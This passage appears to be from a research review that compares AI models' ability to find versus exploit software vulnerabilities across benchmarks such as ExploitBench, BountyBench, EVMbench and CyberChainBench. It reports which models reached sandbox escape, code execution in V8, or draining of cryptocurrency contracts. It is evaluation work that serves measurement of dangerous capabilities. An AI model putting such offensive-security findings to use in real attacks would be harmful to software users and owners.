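SEC-bench Pro is a harder triggering test. It has 344 past bugs: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (the equivalent engine in Firefox) and 137 in the Linux kernel. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models which source files to examine, what type of vulnerability to look for and what kind of error to produce. They withheld the cause and exact location, so models have to search more than in CyberGym. Each model had 90 minutes per bug.

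| Model | V8 | SpiderMonkey | Linux | All 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 201 (58%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 134 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 106 (31%) |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 (4%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 (2%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (1%) |

The three open models score near the bottom of the scale. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 bugs, so its score partly reflects its speed. It succeeded on 61% of the V8 bugs it finished in time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.5. That comparison favours Opus, however, because the bugs a slow model finishes in time are more likely to be easy ones.

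Lee and colleagues also graded the same attempts in several ways. The simplest rule accepts any crash, even if a different bug caused it. CyberGym's rule requires that the input no longer crash the program after the repair. It rejects some valid inputs, for example when the repaired program stops with a harmless error or still contains a closely related bug. For their final scores, they had a language model examine evidence from three versions of the program, then checked its verdicts by hand. The table shows how many V8 bugs two of the models get credit for under each rule.

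| Rule | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| Crash only before the repair | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Right bug, checked by hand | 49 | 23 | 26 |

On the same set of attempts, the two models look equal under CyberGym's rule, but GPT-5.5 has twice as many bugs as the other model under the most careful of the three rules. Across all models and targets, CyberGym's rule rejected 204 of 464 valid successes. That share may be smaller on CyberGym itself, which uses simpler programs and smaller inputs.

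Even a crash that triggers the right bug may be of little use to an attacker. In an earlier round of SEC-bench Pro, models ran their Linux inputs with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on bugs that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, but when Lee and colleagues repeated them without administrator rights, 49 failed. An attacker who is already the administrator has little to gain from such a crash, so the final scores count crashes on these bugs only if they work with ordinary rights.

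### Where each model stalls

ExploitBench is more useful for studying exploitation because it records how far a model gets after the crash. Lee and Brumley gave each of the nine models three independent attempts at each of the 41 bugs, with up to 300 turns per attempt and V8's usual mitigations switched on. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. They limited turns instead of time or money so that a slow or expensive service would not count against the model.

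The table below shows how many bugs each model reached each tier on in at least one of its three attempts. The last column is the engine-level count divided by the triggering count.

| Model | Triggered | Engine level | Whole program | Code execution | Engine level ÷ triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
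| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All nine models can write exploits for V8 if a crash counts as an exploit, but only one can if the test requires code execution. The intermediate tiers show differences between models that neither test captures. Kimi K2.6 triggered more bugs than GLM 5.1 but never got any further, while Gemini triggered fewer than GPT-5.5 but reached the engine level on more. The ratios in the last column are approximate because the grader credits each step separately, so a model can occasionally earn engine-level credit without a crash.

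Four models rarely or never got beyond triggering the bug. Another four regularly reached the engine level but almost never got out of V8's compartment. GPT-5.5 got out on two bugs, and on one of them it could also control what the program did next, which is one step short of running its own code. Mythos Preview reached the engine level on 35 bugs, got out of the compartment on 21 of them (60%), and achieved code execution on 18 of those 21. Lee and Brumley write that the compartment was no barrier to Mythos Preview, but this describes only the 21 bugs on which it got out.

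A higher turn limit might have helped some models. In the attempts that got that far, Mythos Preview needed an average of 139 turns to reach the engine level and 206 to reach the whole program, which left little room before the limit of 300. But the other models' failed attempts did not cluster at the limit, and many ended with turns left, so Lee and Brumley think the models' reasoning limited them more than the number of turns did.

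The type of bug mattered too. The publicly available models did best on a family of bugs in WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in web pages. They never reached the engine level on bugs in V8's compiler, while Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both kinds. Compiler bugs seldom cause a crash because they make the program silently compute the wrong result, so a test that recognizes only crashes would undercount how often models trigger them.

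Nobody knows how many of the 41 bugs permit code execution. Experienced exploit developers had expected some bugs to yield much less than Mythos Preview got from them. In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded by a route that Lee and another expert had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. Expert opinion is therefore an unreliable way to decide which bugs to leave out of an exploitation test.

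ExploitBench does not measure discovery, because the prompt includes the repair. Each model reached the faulty lines on at least 38 of the 41 bugs. Many of the repairs also come with a test that shows part of the problem, so even the scores in the triggering column reflect a good deal of help. A researcher would have to test the same models separately on detection to compare the two abilities.

ExploitBench also has a stricter standard for code execution than some other tests. The attacker's code has to run in the same part of V8 that a malicious web page would reach, whereas ExploitGym accepts any route that lets the model retrieve a protected secret. ExploitBench also requires an exploit to work three times in a row, with the program's memory arranged differently each time. Real attackers may need more, such as an exploit that works when they don't know the browser's exact version.

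### Coaching and the vendor's own tools

Lee and Brumley tested each model in two set-ups, or arms, and GPT-5.5 in a third. The results above come from the main arm, which uses the same plain scaffold for every model. In the coaching arm, the scaffold prompts the model to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate when three quarters of the budget is gone, and to continue if it stops early. In the third arm, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

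| Model and arm | Triggered | Engine level | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, coaching | 32 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 23 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coaching | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6, plain | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6, coaching | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, plain | 37 | 35 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coaching | 38 | 37 | 16 |

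With coaching, GPT-5.5 went from three bugs behind Gemini at the engine level to fourteen ahead. Gemini's count fell partly because about three times as many of its attempts ended early when the connection to the model failed. But GPT-5.5's improvement suggests that it had been giving up on bugs it could take further, or not submitting partial results for them. Its engine-level count rose from 48% of its triggering count to 69%, so using only the plain arm would exaggerate how much worse it is at exploitation than at triggering.

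Codex helped GPT-5.5 about as much as coaching did, and each attempt cost $10, compared with $51 in the plain arm. It also produced the only code execution by a publicly available model, in a single attempt on a bug where GPT-5.5 had already come within one step of success in the plain scaffold. Neither arm brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview's 18. The scaffold can evidently change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it doesn't explain the largest gap in this test.

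### Supplying the facts about the bug

To measure exploitation by itself, a tester can tell the model everything it would have learned by detecting the bug. Zhang and colleagues did this in POMA by giving GPT-5.5, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Qwen-3.6-plus verified facts about the flaws in 30 capture-the-flag tasks, hacking puzzles in which the player has to retrieve a secret text called the flag. All four models used the same simple scaffold.

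The models scored between 0.755 and 0.780 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how executable their attack code was. Also giving them a ready-made strategy and a partly written program changed no model's score by more than 0.018. Each model tried each task only once under each condition, so differences this small aren't enough to rank the models. The result suggests that their remaining problems were mostly in carrying out the attack, since knowing the flaw and the plan was not enough to solve them.

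Other results in POMA support the same conclusion. Sonnet 5 passed the strategy stage on 17 of 55 tasks but the implementation stage on none, although the second stage may simply have had a stricter pass mark. In a smaller experiment with 72 trials, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of necessary details that the models put in the right place in their code. Giving the models accurate facts raised this share from 7% to 42%. It reached 100% only when the researchers also specified where each detail belonged, which left the models much less to work out themselves. Knowing about a bug therefore helps a great deal with exploiting it, but a large part of the task remains.

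The models also struggled to build on partial success. Zhang and colleagues examined 447 revisions that models made to their attack code after feedback. Only 8% brought the attack measurably closer to its goal, while 85% made no difference and 7% undid earlier progress. A model that only has to report a bug can avoid most of this revision work.

POMA records the furthest point at which the target program's behaviour confirms progress. A simple pass rate would have barely distinguished between the attempts, because only one of the 157 traced attempts captured the flag. In 114 of the attempts, the model had sent its input but had no evidence that it had achieved anything.

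POMA also includes a triggering test with 10 real bugs. The models received each bug's description, a log of the original crash and the fix, but none of the 10 results fully matched the intended bug. Four inputs were in a format that the program couldn't read, and four caused an unrelated crash. Models have scored above 90% on CyberGym. The difference is probably due to POMA's deliberately basic scaffold, its requirement that the crash itself match the original, and its small sample, since 10 bugs are too few to estimate a success rate.

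### Why contests and simulated networks can't show which skill failed

In most capture-the-flag contests, nobody tells the player what the flaw is, so getting the flag requires both detection and exploitation. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw with probability d, and exploits a flaw it has found with probability e. Its chance of success is

d × e

A model that finds 90% of the flaws and exploits 30% of those exploits 27% of all the flaws, and so does a model that finds 30% and exploits 90% of those. The contest gives both the same score, even though the first is better at finding flaws and the second is better at exploiting them.

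Cyber ranges make this problem worse because they contain more steps. A range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break through. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes its ranges as networks of machines and vulnerabilities "arranged into sequential attack chains". A model with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps has only a 35% chance of completing the whole chain. It could fail because it chose a poor target or forgot a password, as well as because an exploit failed.

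Cooling Tower, one of the AI Security Institute's ranges, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 failed it after getting stuck in the ordinary office network that comes first, according to The Decoder. The test therefore never measured the model's skill at attacking the control system. The institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

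The AI Security Institute's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of GPT-6.2 Astra runs as 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave that model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

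A success on Zero Energy is more informative than a failure, because a model that succeeds must have managed every step its route required. But the jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 could come from better detection, better exploitation or better planning over several hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at only one kind of step, improving that one skill might have been enough to produce the jump.

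The same ambiguity affects tests on real systems. In FrontierCyber, some challenges may require a model to discover a new vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The medium challenges may rely more on a skill that the model lacks, but the totals don't show which skill.

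End-to-end tests would be more useful for comparing the skills if testers published what happened at each step. For every attempt, they could record which flaws the model found, which it triggered and what access it gained. OpenAI's Linux pipeline already has separate stages for discovery, validation and exploitability. If OpenAI ran several models through it and counted the bugs that entered and left each stage, readers could see where each model falls behind.

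## Testing the same models on both skills

Only a few studies have tested the same agents (the same models in the same scaffolds) on both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. BountyBench used flaws in ordinary software, while EVMbench and CyberChainBench used smart contracts, the self-executing programs that hold cryptocurrency. The security company Forescout used short practice programs. The results are mixed on whether agents that are better at one skill are also better at the other, partly because none of these studies publishes separate scores for both skills on the same set of bugs.

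### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned its finder a reward from a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. In the Exploit task, an agent receives the finder's report, including the steps for reproducing the problem, and a script that checks whether the attack worked. In the Detect task, it receives the code, a running copy of the system and any logins it needs, but no information about the flaw.

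To pass the Detect task, the agent has to write an attack that works on the current version of the system and fails on a version without the flaw. An attack that visibly breaks the running system, for example by deleting data, also counts. This rule excludes false alarms, but it means that Detect measures discovery and exploitation together.

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code (running Claude 3.7 Sonnet), Codex and a plain scaffold of their own. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

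| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Detect ÷ Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 26% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 15% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 9% |
| Plain scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 7% |
| Plain scaffold, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 7% |
| Plain scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 6% |
| Plain scaffold, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Plain scaffold, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0% |

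Codex with o3-high came first on Detect but fourth on Exploit, while GPT-4.1 came third on Exploit and solved no Detect task. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.24. But even the best agent solved just 5 of the 40 Detect tasks, so the Detect scores are bunched near zero (a floor effect), and one more success would move an agent several places. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the scores would vary with a different selection of systems and bugs, and found no significant difference between any two agents on either task.

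The last column is a rough estimate of how often each agent discovered a flaw. As in a capture-the-flag contest, the Detect score should be about d × e, where d is the chance of finding a flaw and e is the chance of exploiting it once found. Dividing the Detect score by the Exploit score, used as an estimate of e, gives d. This result is probably too low, because an agent that finds a flaw by itself has no report with steps to follow, so its real e is lower than its Exploit score. Still, e would have to be many times lower to explain the Detect scores, which suggests that most agents rarely found the flaws.

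Zhang and colleagues also ran Detect with hints. One version names the type of weakness, such as a missing permission check, and another adds the title of the bounty report. Knowing the type raised the total reward value of the flaws that the eight agents found from $9,700 to $18,705, although the value fell for two of the agents. With both hints, every agent's success rate was clearly above zero. Running all eight agents cost $1,175 without hints, $977 with both hints and $384 with the full report.

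These steps are informative because the bugs and agents stay the same while the agent's knowledge changes. In the last step, however, the agent has both the full report and a script that defines success, so part of the improvement may come from a clearer goal rather than more knowledge.

### EVMbench and the discovery bottleneck

OpenAI released EVMbench in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. In Detect mode, agents audit a project's smart contracts and get credit for finding each flaw that human auditors had already identified (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). In Exploit mode, they must drain funds from contracts on a private test blockchain.

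*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) describes the scoring in more detail. The Detect mode covers 120 flaws from 40 audits, and a language model judges whether each flaw appears in the agent's report. False reports don't lower the score, so it measures only the share of those flaws that the agent finds. The Exploit mode covers 24 flaws in 16 tasks, and an agent that takes only some of the money gets partial credit.

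Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on Detect (45.6%), and GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on Exploit (72.2%). EVMbench concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". On this view, an agent can usually exploit a flaw it knows about, and most failures come from not finding the flaw.

Peng and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment in which hints raised an agent's Exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. They also quote figures for GPT-5.2, which scored 62.5% without hints, 76.4% when told which mechanism was broken, and 95.8% with additional hints related to the grading.

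The detailed figures support the conclusion less well than the overall rise does. If discovery were the only obstacle, GPT-5.2 should have earned nearly all the available points once it was told which mechanism was broken, but it still missed almost a quarter of them. More than half of the total improvement, 19 of 33 points, came only with the grading hints. The agent may have understood the flaw without knowing what kind of attack would count, or it may have needed more help to build one.

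OpenAI suggests that Detect scores are also low because agents sometimes stop after reporting one problem, even though the project contains several. In Exploit mode, by contrast, an agent has an explicit goal and can keep trying until it has drained the funds. An agent that stops early scores low for reasons that have little to do with how well it understands code, and a different instruction might raise its score.

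### Flaws that may not exist

The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed some of EVMbench's entries and argued that at least four flaws rated high-severity are not exploitable in practice. One supposed attack relies on a number wrapping around below zero, but the contract's programming language stops the transaction instead. Another requires the attacker to cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but an existing check blocks the second cancellation.

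When an entry lists a vulnerability that isn't real, an agent that correctly judges the code safe loses a point, and one that reports the false vulnerability gains a point. Four such entries out of 120 can shift a Detect score by up to 3.3 percentage points. OpenZeppelin checked only audits from after August 2025, so other entries may be wrong too. It sells audits and is developing AI auditing tools, so it has a commercial interest in how a competitor's benchmark is judged, but its objections are specific enough for other experts to check.

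OpenAI's announcement now gives 117 flaws instead of 120, and a top Exploit score of 71.0% instead of 72.2%. It doesn't explain the changes or mention OpenZeppelin's objections. The two sets of hint results suggest that the Exploit mode also shrank, from 24 tasks to 23, since 15 out of 24 is 62.5% and 15 out of 23 is 65.2%.

### Fifteen agents on EVMbench's tasks

Peng and colleagues reran EVMbench's original tasks and reported both scores for 15 agents. The labels "low" to "xhigh" indicate how much the model reasons before it answers.

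| Agent | Detect | Rank | Exploit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 1 | 58.3% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, custom tools | 37.5% | 2 | 20.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 3 | 32.0% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 4 | 36.1% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 5 | 61.1% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 28.3% | 6= | 23.6% | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 28.3% | 6= | 29.2% | 11= |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 27.5% | 8 | 41.7% | 6 |
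| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 9 | 29.2% | 11= |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 25.8% | 10 | 16.7% | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, xhigh | 25.0% | 11 | 45.8% | 4= |
| GPT-5.2, low | 24.2% | 12 | 37.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 22.5% | 13 | 41.4% | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 21.7% | 14 | 49.7% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 15 | 45.8% | 4= |

Claude Opus 4.6 is near the top on both tasks, but most other agents rank differently on the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first on detection but low on exploitation. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous version, is last on detection but tied for fourth on exploitation, and GPT-5.3-Codex also ranks higher on exploitation than on detection. The rank correlation between the two tasks is −0.19. Several of the agents are the same model at different settings, and averaging their results leaves eight models with a rank correlation of about zero.

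The two skills may still be related, because the Exploit scores contain a lot of random error. With only 24 points available, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and most agents had a single run. GPT-5.2 scored from 16.7% to 37.5% on Exploit, and its best result came from the setting with the least reasoning. Random error pulls the correlation between two tests towards zero, even if the underlying skills are closely related.

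### CyberChainBench

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 real attacks in which someone stole cryptocurrency. Agents work on a copy of the blockchain as it was at the time, with the original balances and all the other contracts the target depended on.

For detection, an agent receives the address of a contract. It has to name the faulty function and the type of flaw, out of five types, and gets no credit if either is wrong. For exploitation, it receives the function and the type of flaw and has to write a working attack. The score is the agent's profit divided by the real attacker's profit, up to 1. Agents have 30 minutes and can test as many attacks as they like, but only the best one counts. The exploitation scores cover 200 of the 541 cases.

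| Agent | Detection | Rank | Exploitation | Rank | Function named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 1 | 43.7% | 1 | 50.8% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 2 | 20.2% | 7 | 47.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 3 | 42.3% | 3 | 47.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 4 | 43.3% | 2 | 48.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9% | 5 | 37.4% | 4 | 42.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 6 | 36.6% | 5 | 37.0% |
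| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 17.7% | 7 | 17.5% | 8 | 22.2% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 16.8% | 8 | 24.9% | 6 | 26.2% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 6.5% | 9 | 3.6% | 10 | 7.6% |
| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.7 | 4.6% | 10 | 12.0% | 9 | 7.6% |

Here the two skills clearly go together. The rank correlation is 0.77, and it rises to 0.95 without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only agent whose two ranks differ by more than two places. The contrast with EVMbench is partly due to the larger number of bugs, which makes the scores more reliable. The agents also differ more in strength, and weak models like Kimi K2.6 do badly at both tasks, which raises the correlation. Among the five agents with the best detection scores, the correlation is only 0.3, although five are too few for a reliable estimate.

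In CyberChainBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection score is about the same as GPT-5.5's, but its exploitation score is less than half as high. It is the most interesting exception because the same pattern appears on EVMbench's tasks, in a different scaffold. Gemini cost $14.92 per exploitation case in CyberChainBench, more than any other agent, compared with $2.39 for GPT-5.5, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. Huang and colleagues report that it reached profitable attacks later and more often got stuck after taking only part of the money. The weakness may be specific to smart contracts, because in ExploitBench's plain scaffold, Gemini got beyond a crash on more browser bugs than GPT-5.5 did.

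The ranking also depends on how exploitation is scored. GPT-5.4 is second by average share of the original profit, but only fifth by total money taken, with $25.3 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million and GLM-5.1 took $35.0 million. The typical theft in the collection was about $49,000 and the average was $2.1 million, so a few huge cases dominate the dollar totals. The average share is better for comparing skill because it counts each bug equally.

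Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label each case as easy, medium or hard, based on how complex the known exploit is. All ten agents' detection scores fell from easy to medium cases, and again from medium to hard. But four of the five strongest exploiters had higher exploitation scores on medium cases than on easy ones. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 50.5% on medium cases and 39.8% on easy ones. The labels therefore predict detection more consistently than exploitation, even though they are based on exploit complexity.

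### Forescout's tests

Forescout tested a much wider range of models between February and April 2025, including some that criminals advertise on underground forums. It planned to test more than 50, but some were unavailable, and its tables give results for 44. In two recognition tasks, models had to identify the flaw in about 350 lines of code. In two exploitation tasks, on different programs, they had to produce an attack that ran the attacker's own code. Forescout's researchers helped with the exploits by running commands, reporting errors and steering models away from dead ends.

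The failure rates were 48% and 55% on the recognition tasks, and 66% and 93% on the exploitation tasks. The 93% figure overstates the difficulty of the harder exploitation task, because most models that failed the easier one never attempted it, and Forescout counted them as failures. Of the 15 models that passed the easier task, 12 (80%) failed the harder one.

The results for individual models make it possible to compare success on the easier task of each kind.

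| | Exploited the easier program | Did not exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the easier flaw | 15 models | 8 models |
| Did not recognize it | 0 models | 21 models |

If the two skills were unrelated, only about 8 of the 15 models that succeeded at the exploit task would have passed the recognition task. But the 21 models in the bottom row include all 16 that Forescout downloaded and ran itself. Some of these produced unusable output, and one was only a 132-megabyte file. Without those 16, only 5 models failed the recognition task, and about 12 of the 15 would have passed it even if the skills were unrelated. The table therefore mostly shows that very weak models fail at both tasks.

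On the harder tasks, by contrast, no model fully succeeded at both skills. DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini-high were the only models to pass the harder exploitation task, and all three gave only a partly correct answer to the harder recognition task. The 11 models that answered the recognition task correctly all failed the harder exploit or never attempted it. There was only one harder task of each kind, so the choice of tasks could easily explain this result. Forescout also didn't check how often models reported flaws that weren't there.

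In 2026, Forescout repeated the four tasks with eight newer models, which now had to write the exploits without human help. It also added a discovery task using OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages for Wi-Fi networks. Forescout chose an old version with known flaws, removed some of the easier ones, and asked each model five times to find a critical flaw that would let a remote attacker run code.

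| Model | Recognition tasks passed | Exploitation tasks passed | Successful OpenNDS runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
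| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 of 2 | Refused | 0 of 5 |

The models all scored at or near the maximum on recognition, so recognition can't explain why only some of them can write exploits. Their discovery results still differ, but not always in the same way as their exploitation results. Kimi K2.5 passed both exploitation tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, yet reported nonexistent or unexploitable flaws in all five OpenNDS runs. If it had Claude Opus 4.6's 60% chance of success per run, it would fail all five only about 1% of the time. A difference between one success and none is much weaker evidence, since a model with a 20% chance per run fails all five about a third of the time.

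In the exploitation tasks, several models identified a flaw but couldn't exploit it. DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 identified the flaw in the easier program and made the program crash, but couldn't take control of it. Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5 identified the flaw in the harder program but failed to exploit it.

### Why a higher exploitation score doesn't show greater skill

In BountyBench, every agent scored higher on exploitation than on detection, and so did most agents in the other two benchmarks. This doesn't mean the agents are better at exploitation, because the detection and exploitation tests differ in several ways that affect their difficulty.

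| Test | Flaws for detection | Flaws for exploitation | What the agent knows about the flaw before exploiting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 40 | The same 40 | The full report and a script that checks for success |
| EVMbench | 120 | 24 | Apparently nothing, except in the hint experiment |
| CyberChainBench | 541 | 200 of them | The type of flaw and the function |
| Forescout, 2025 | 2 | 2 others | The source code of a short program |

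EVMbench shows how much the selection of bugs matters. A score of 72.2% in its Exploit mode corresponds to about 17 of the 24 flaws. An agent that found only those 17 flaws would score 14% in Detect mode. It would appear five times better at exploitation, even though it had exploited every flaw it found. This selection problem is probably smaller in CyberChainBench, because the scores by difficulty suggest that its 200 exploitation cases have about the same mix of easy, medium and hard cases as the full set of 541.

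The scoring rule can reverse the result. Under CyberChainBench's official rule, seven of the ten agents score higher on exploitation than on detection. If naming the right function were enough for detection, only MiniMax M2.7 would score higher on exploitation. In many of the wrong answers about vulnerability type, the agent confuses faulty arithmetic with a manipulable price, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is ambiguous. An agent that finds the right function but confuses these two types may well know enough to fix the bug.

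These differences affect rankings less because every agent takes the same two tests, so an easy exploitation test is easy for all of them. A ranking can still mislead when one test also measures the other skill, as in BountyBench, or when an agent does unusually well on the bugs in the smaller set.

### What a paired test needs

A paired test should measure detection and exploitation on the same bugs. CyberChainBench nearly does this, and would do so fully if it reported separate detection scores for its 200 exploitation cases. The test also needs many bugs, because a score near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 24 bugs, 8 points with 40 and 3.5 points with 200. Running an agent several times on each bug would show how much of its result is luck.

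A test of exploitation alone has to reveal the flaw, so agents can't have the same information as in the detection test. The exploitation test should add only what a perfect detection answer would contain. CyberChainBench does this by supplying the flaw's type and the function containing it, the same two facts that the agent had to name for detection. BountyBench reveals much more, because the report it supplies explains how to reproduce the flaw. The code, tools and time limit should be the same in both tests. CyberChainBench doesn't fully match the tools, since agents can check the profit of each attempted exploit but get no feedback on a detection answer.

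Both parts must test the same agents, with the same model version, scaffold and reasoning setting. GPT-5.2's best setting on EVMbench's Detect tasks was different from its best setting on the Exploit tasks, so pairing its two best scores would combine results from two different agents. Each part should start in a new session so that an agent can't use notes from its detection attempt when it writes the exploit.

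A test of both skills should score them separately. An agent should get credit for detecting a flaw even if it can't exploit it, and it should try to exploit every flaw, including those it missed. The detection test should include repaired code to measure specificity, meaning how often agents correctly report that a flaw is absent. Neither EVMbench nor CyberChainBench includes repaired code. BountyBench already has repaired code for each of its 40 flaws, so a researcher could ask agents to judge both versions and then run the Exploit task with a shorter report that omits the attack steps.

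Publishing the outcome for each agent and bug would let other researchers check whether an agent exploits the same bugs it detects. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page presents results this way for 10 agents and 24 tasks, but only 28% of the 240 combinations (about 67) have a result, so few bugs are likely to have both a Detect and an Exploit result for the same agent.

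## Comparing one model generation with the next

Models from different developers differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one is better at exploitation. Successive models from one developer are easier to compare because the developer often runs the same tests on them in the same scaffold. Each new model should improve at both detection and exploitation if the two depend on one ability, but should sometimes improve greatly at one and barely at the other if they are separate.

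Researchers should compare how much each skill improved from one model to the next, not just check that both scores rose, because AI models improve at almost everything over time. Suppose a developer's four successive models detect 20%, 30%, 60% and 65% of bugs, and exploit 5%, 25%, 30% and 60%. Both scores rise every time, so the rank correlation between them is 1. But detection improved by 10, 30 and 5 percentage points, while exploitation improved by 20, 5 and 30. The largest gain in each skill came with the smallest gain in the other, so the rank correlation between the gains is −1.

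### The Firefox experiment

In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and that they sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity.

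Ben Asher and colleagues then gave the model the bugs they had reported and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000, and only two worked. Even so, they thought the gap between models' ability to find bugs and their ability to exploit them was unlikely to last very long.

A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. In 29 more attempts, it gained partial control of the program.

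Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the test report released with the model, shows that 181 is a number of attempts, not bugs. The test consisted of 250 attempts, five on each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. The prompt specified a starting group, but the model could switch to a more promising bug. Nearly all the successful attempts used the same two bugs. Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

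Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. For discovery, this is the closest counterpart to Opus 4.6's 22 vulnerabilities.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found in Firefox | 22 | 271 | 12-fold |
| Attempts that produced an exploit | 0.8% | 72.4% | 90-fold |
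| Different bugs exploited | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |

Exploitation improved far more than discovery by one measure and less than discovery by another. The share of successful attempts mainly measures how reliably a model succeeds when at least one suitable bug is available. The number of different bugs exploited measures how widely the model can apply the skill, and is the figure to use when comparing detection and exploitation bug by bug.

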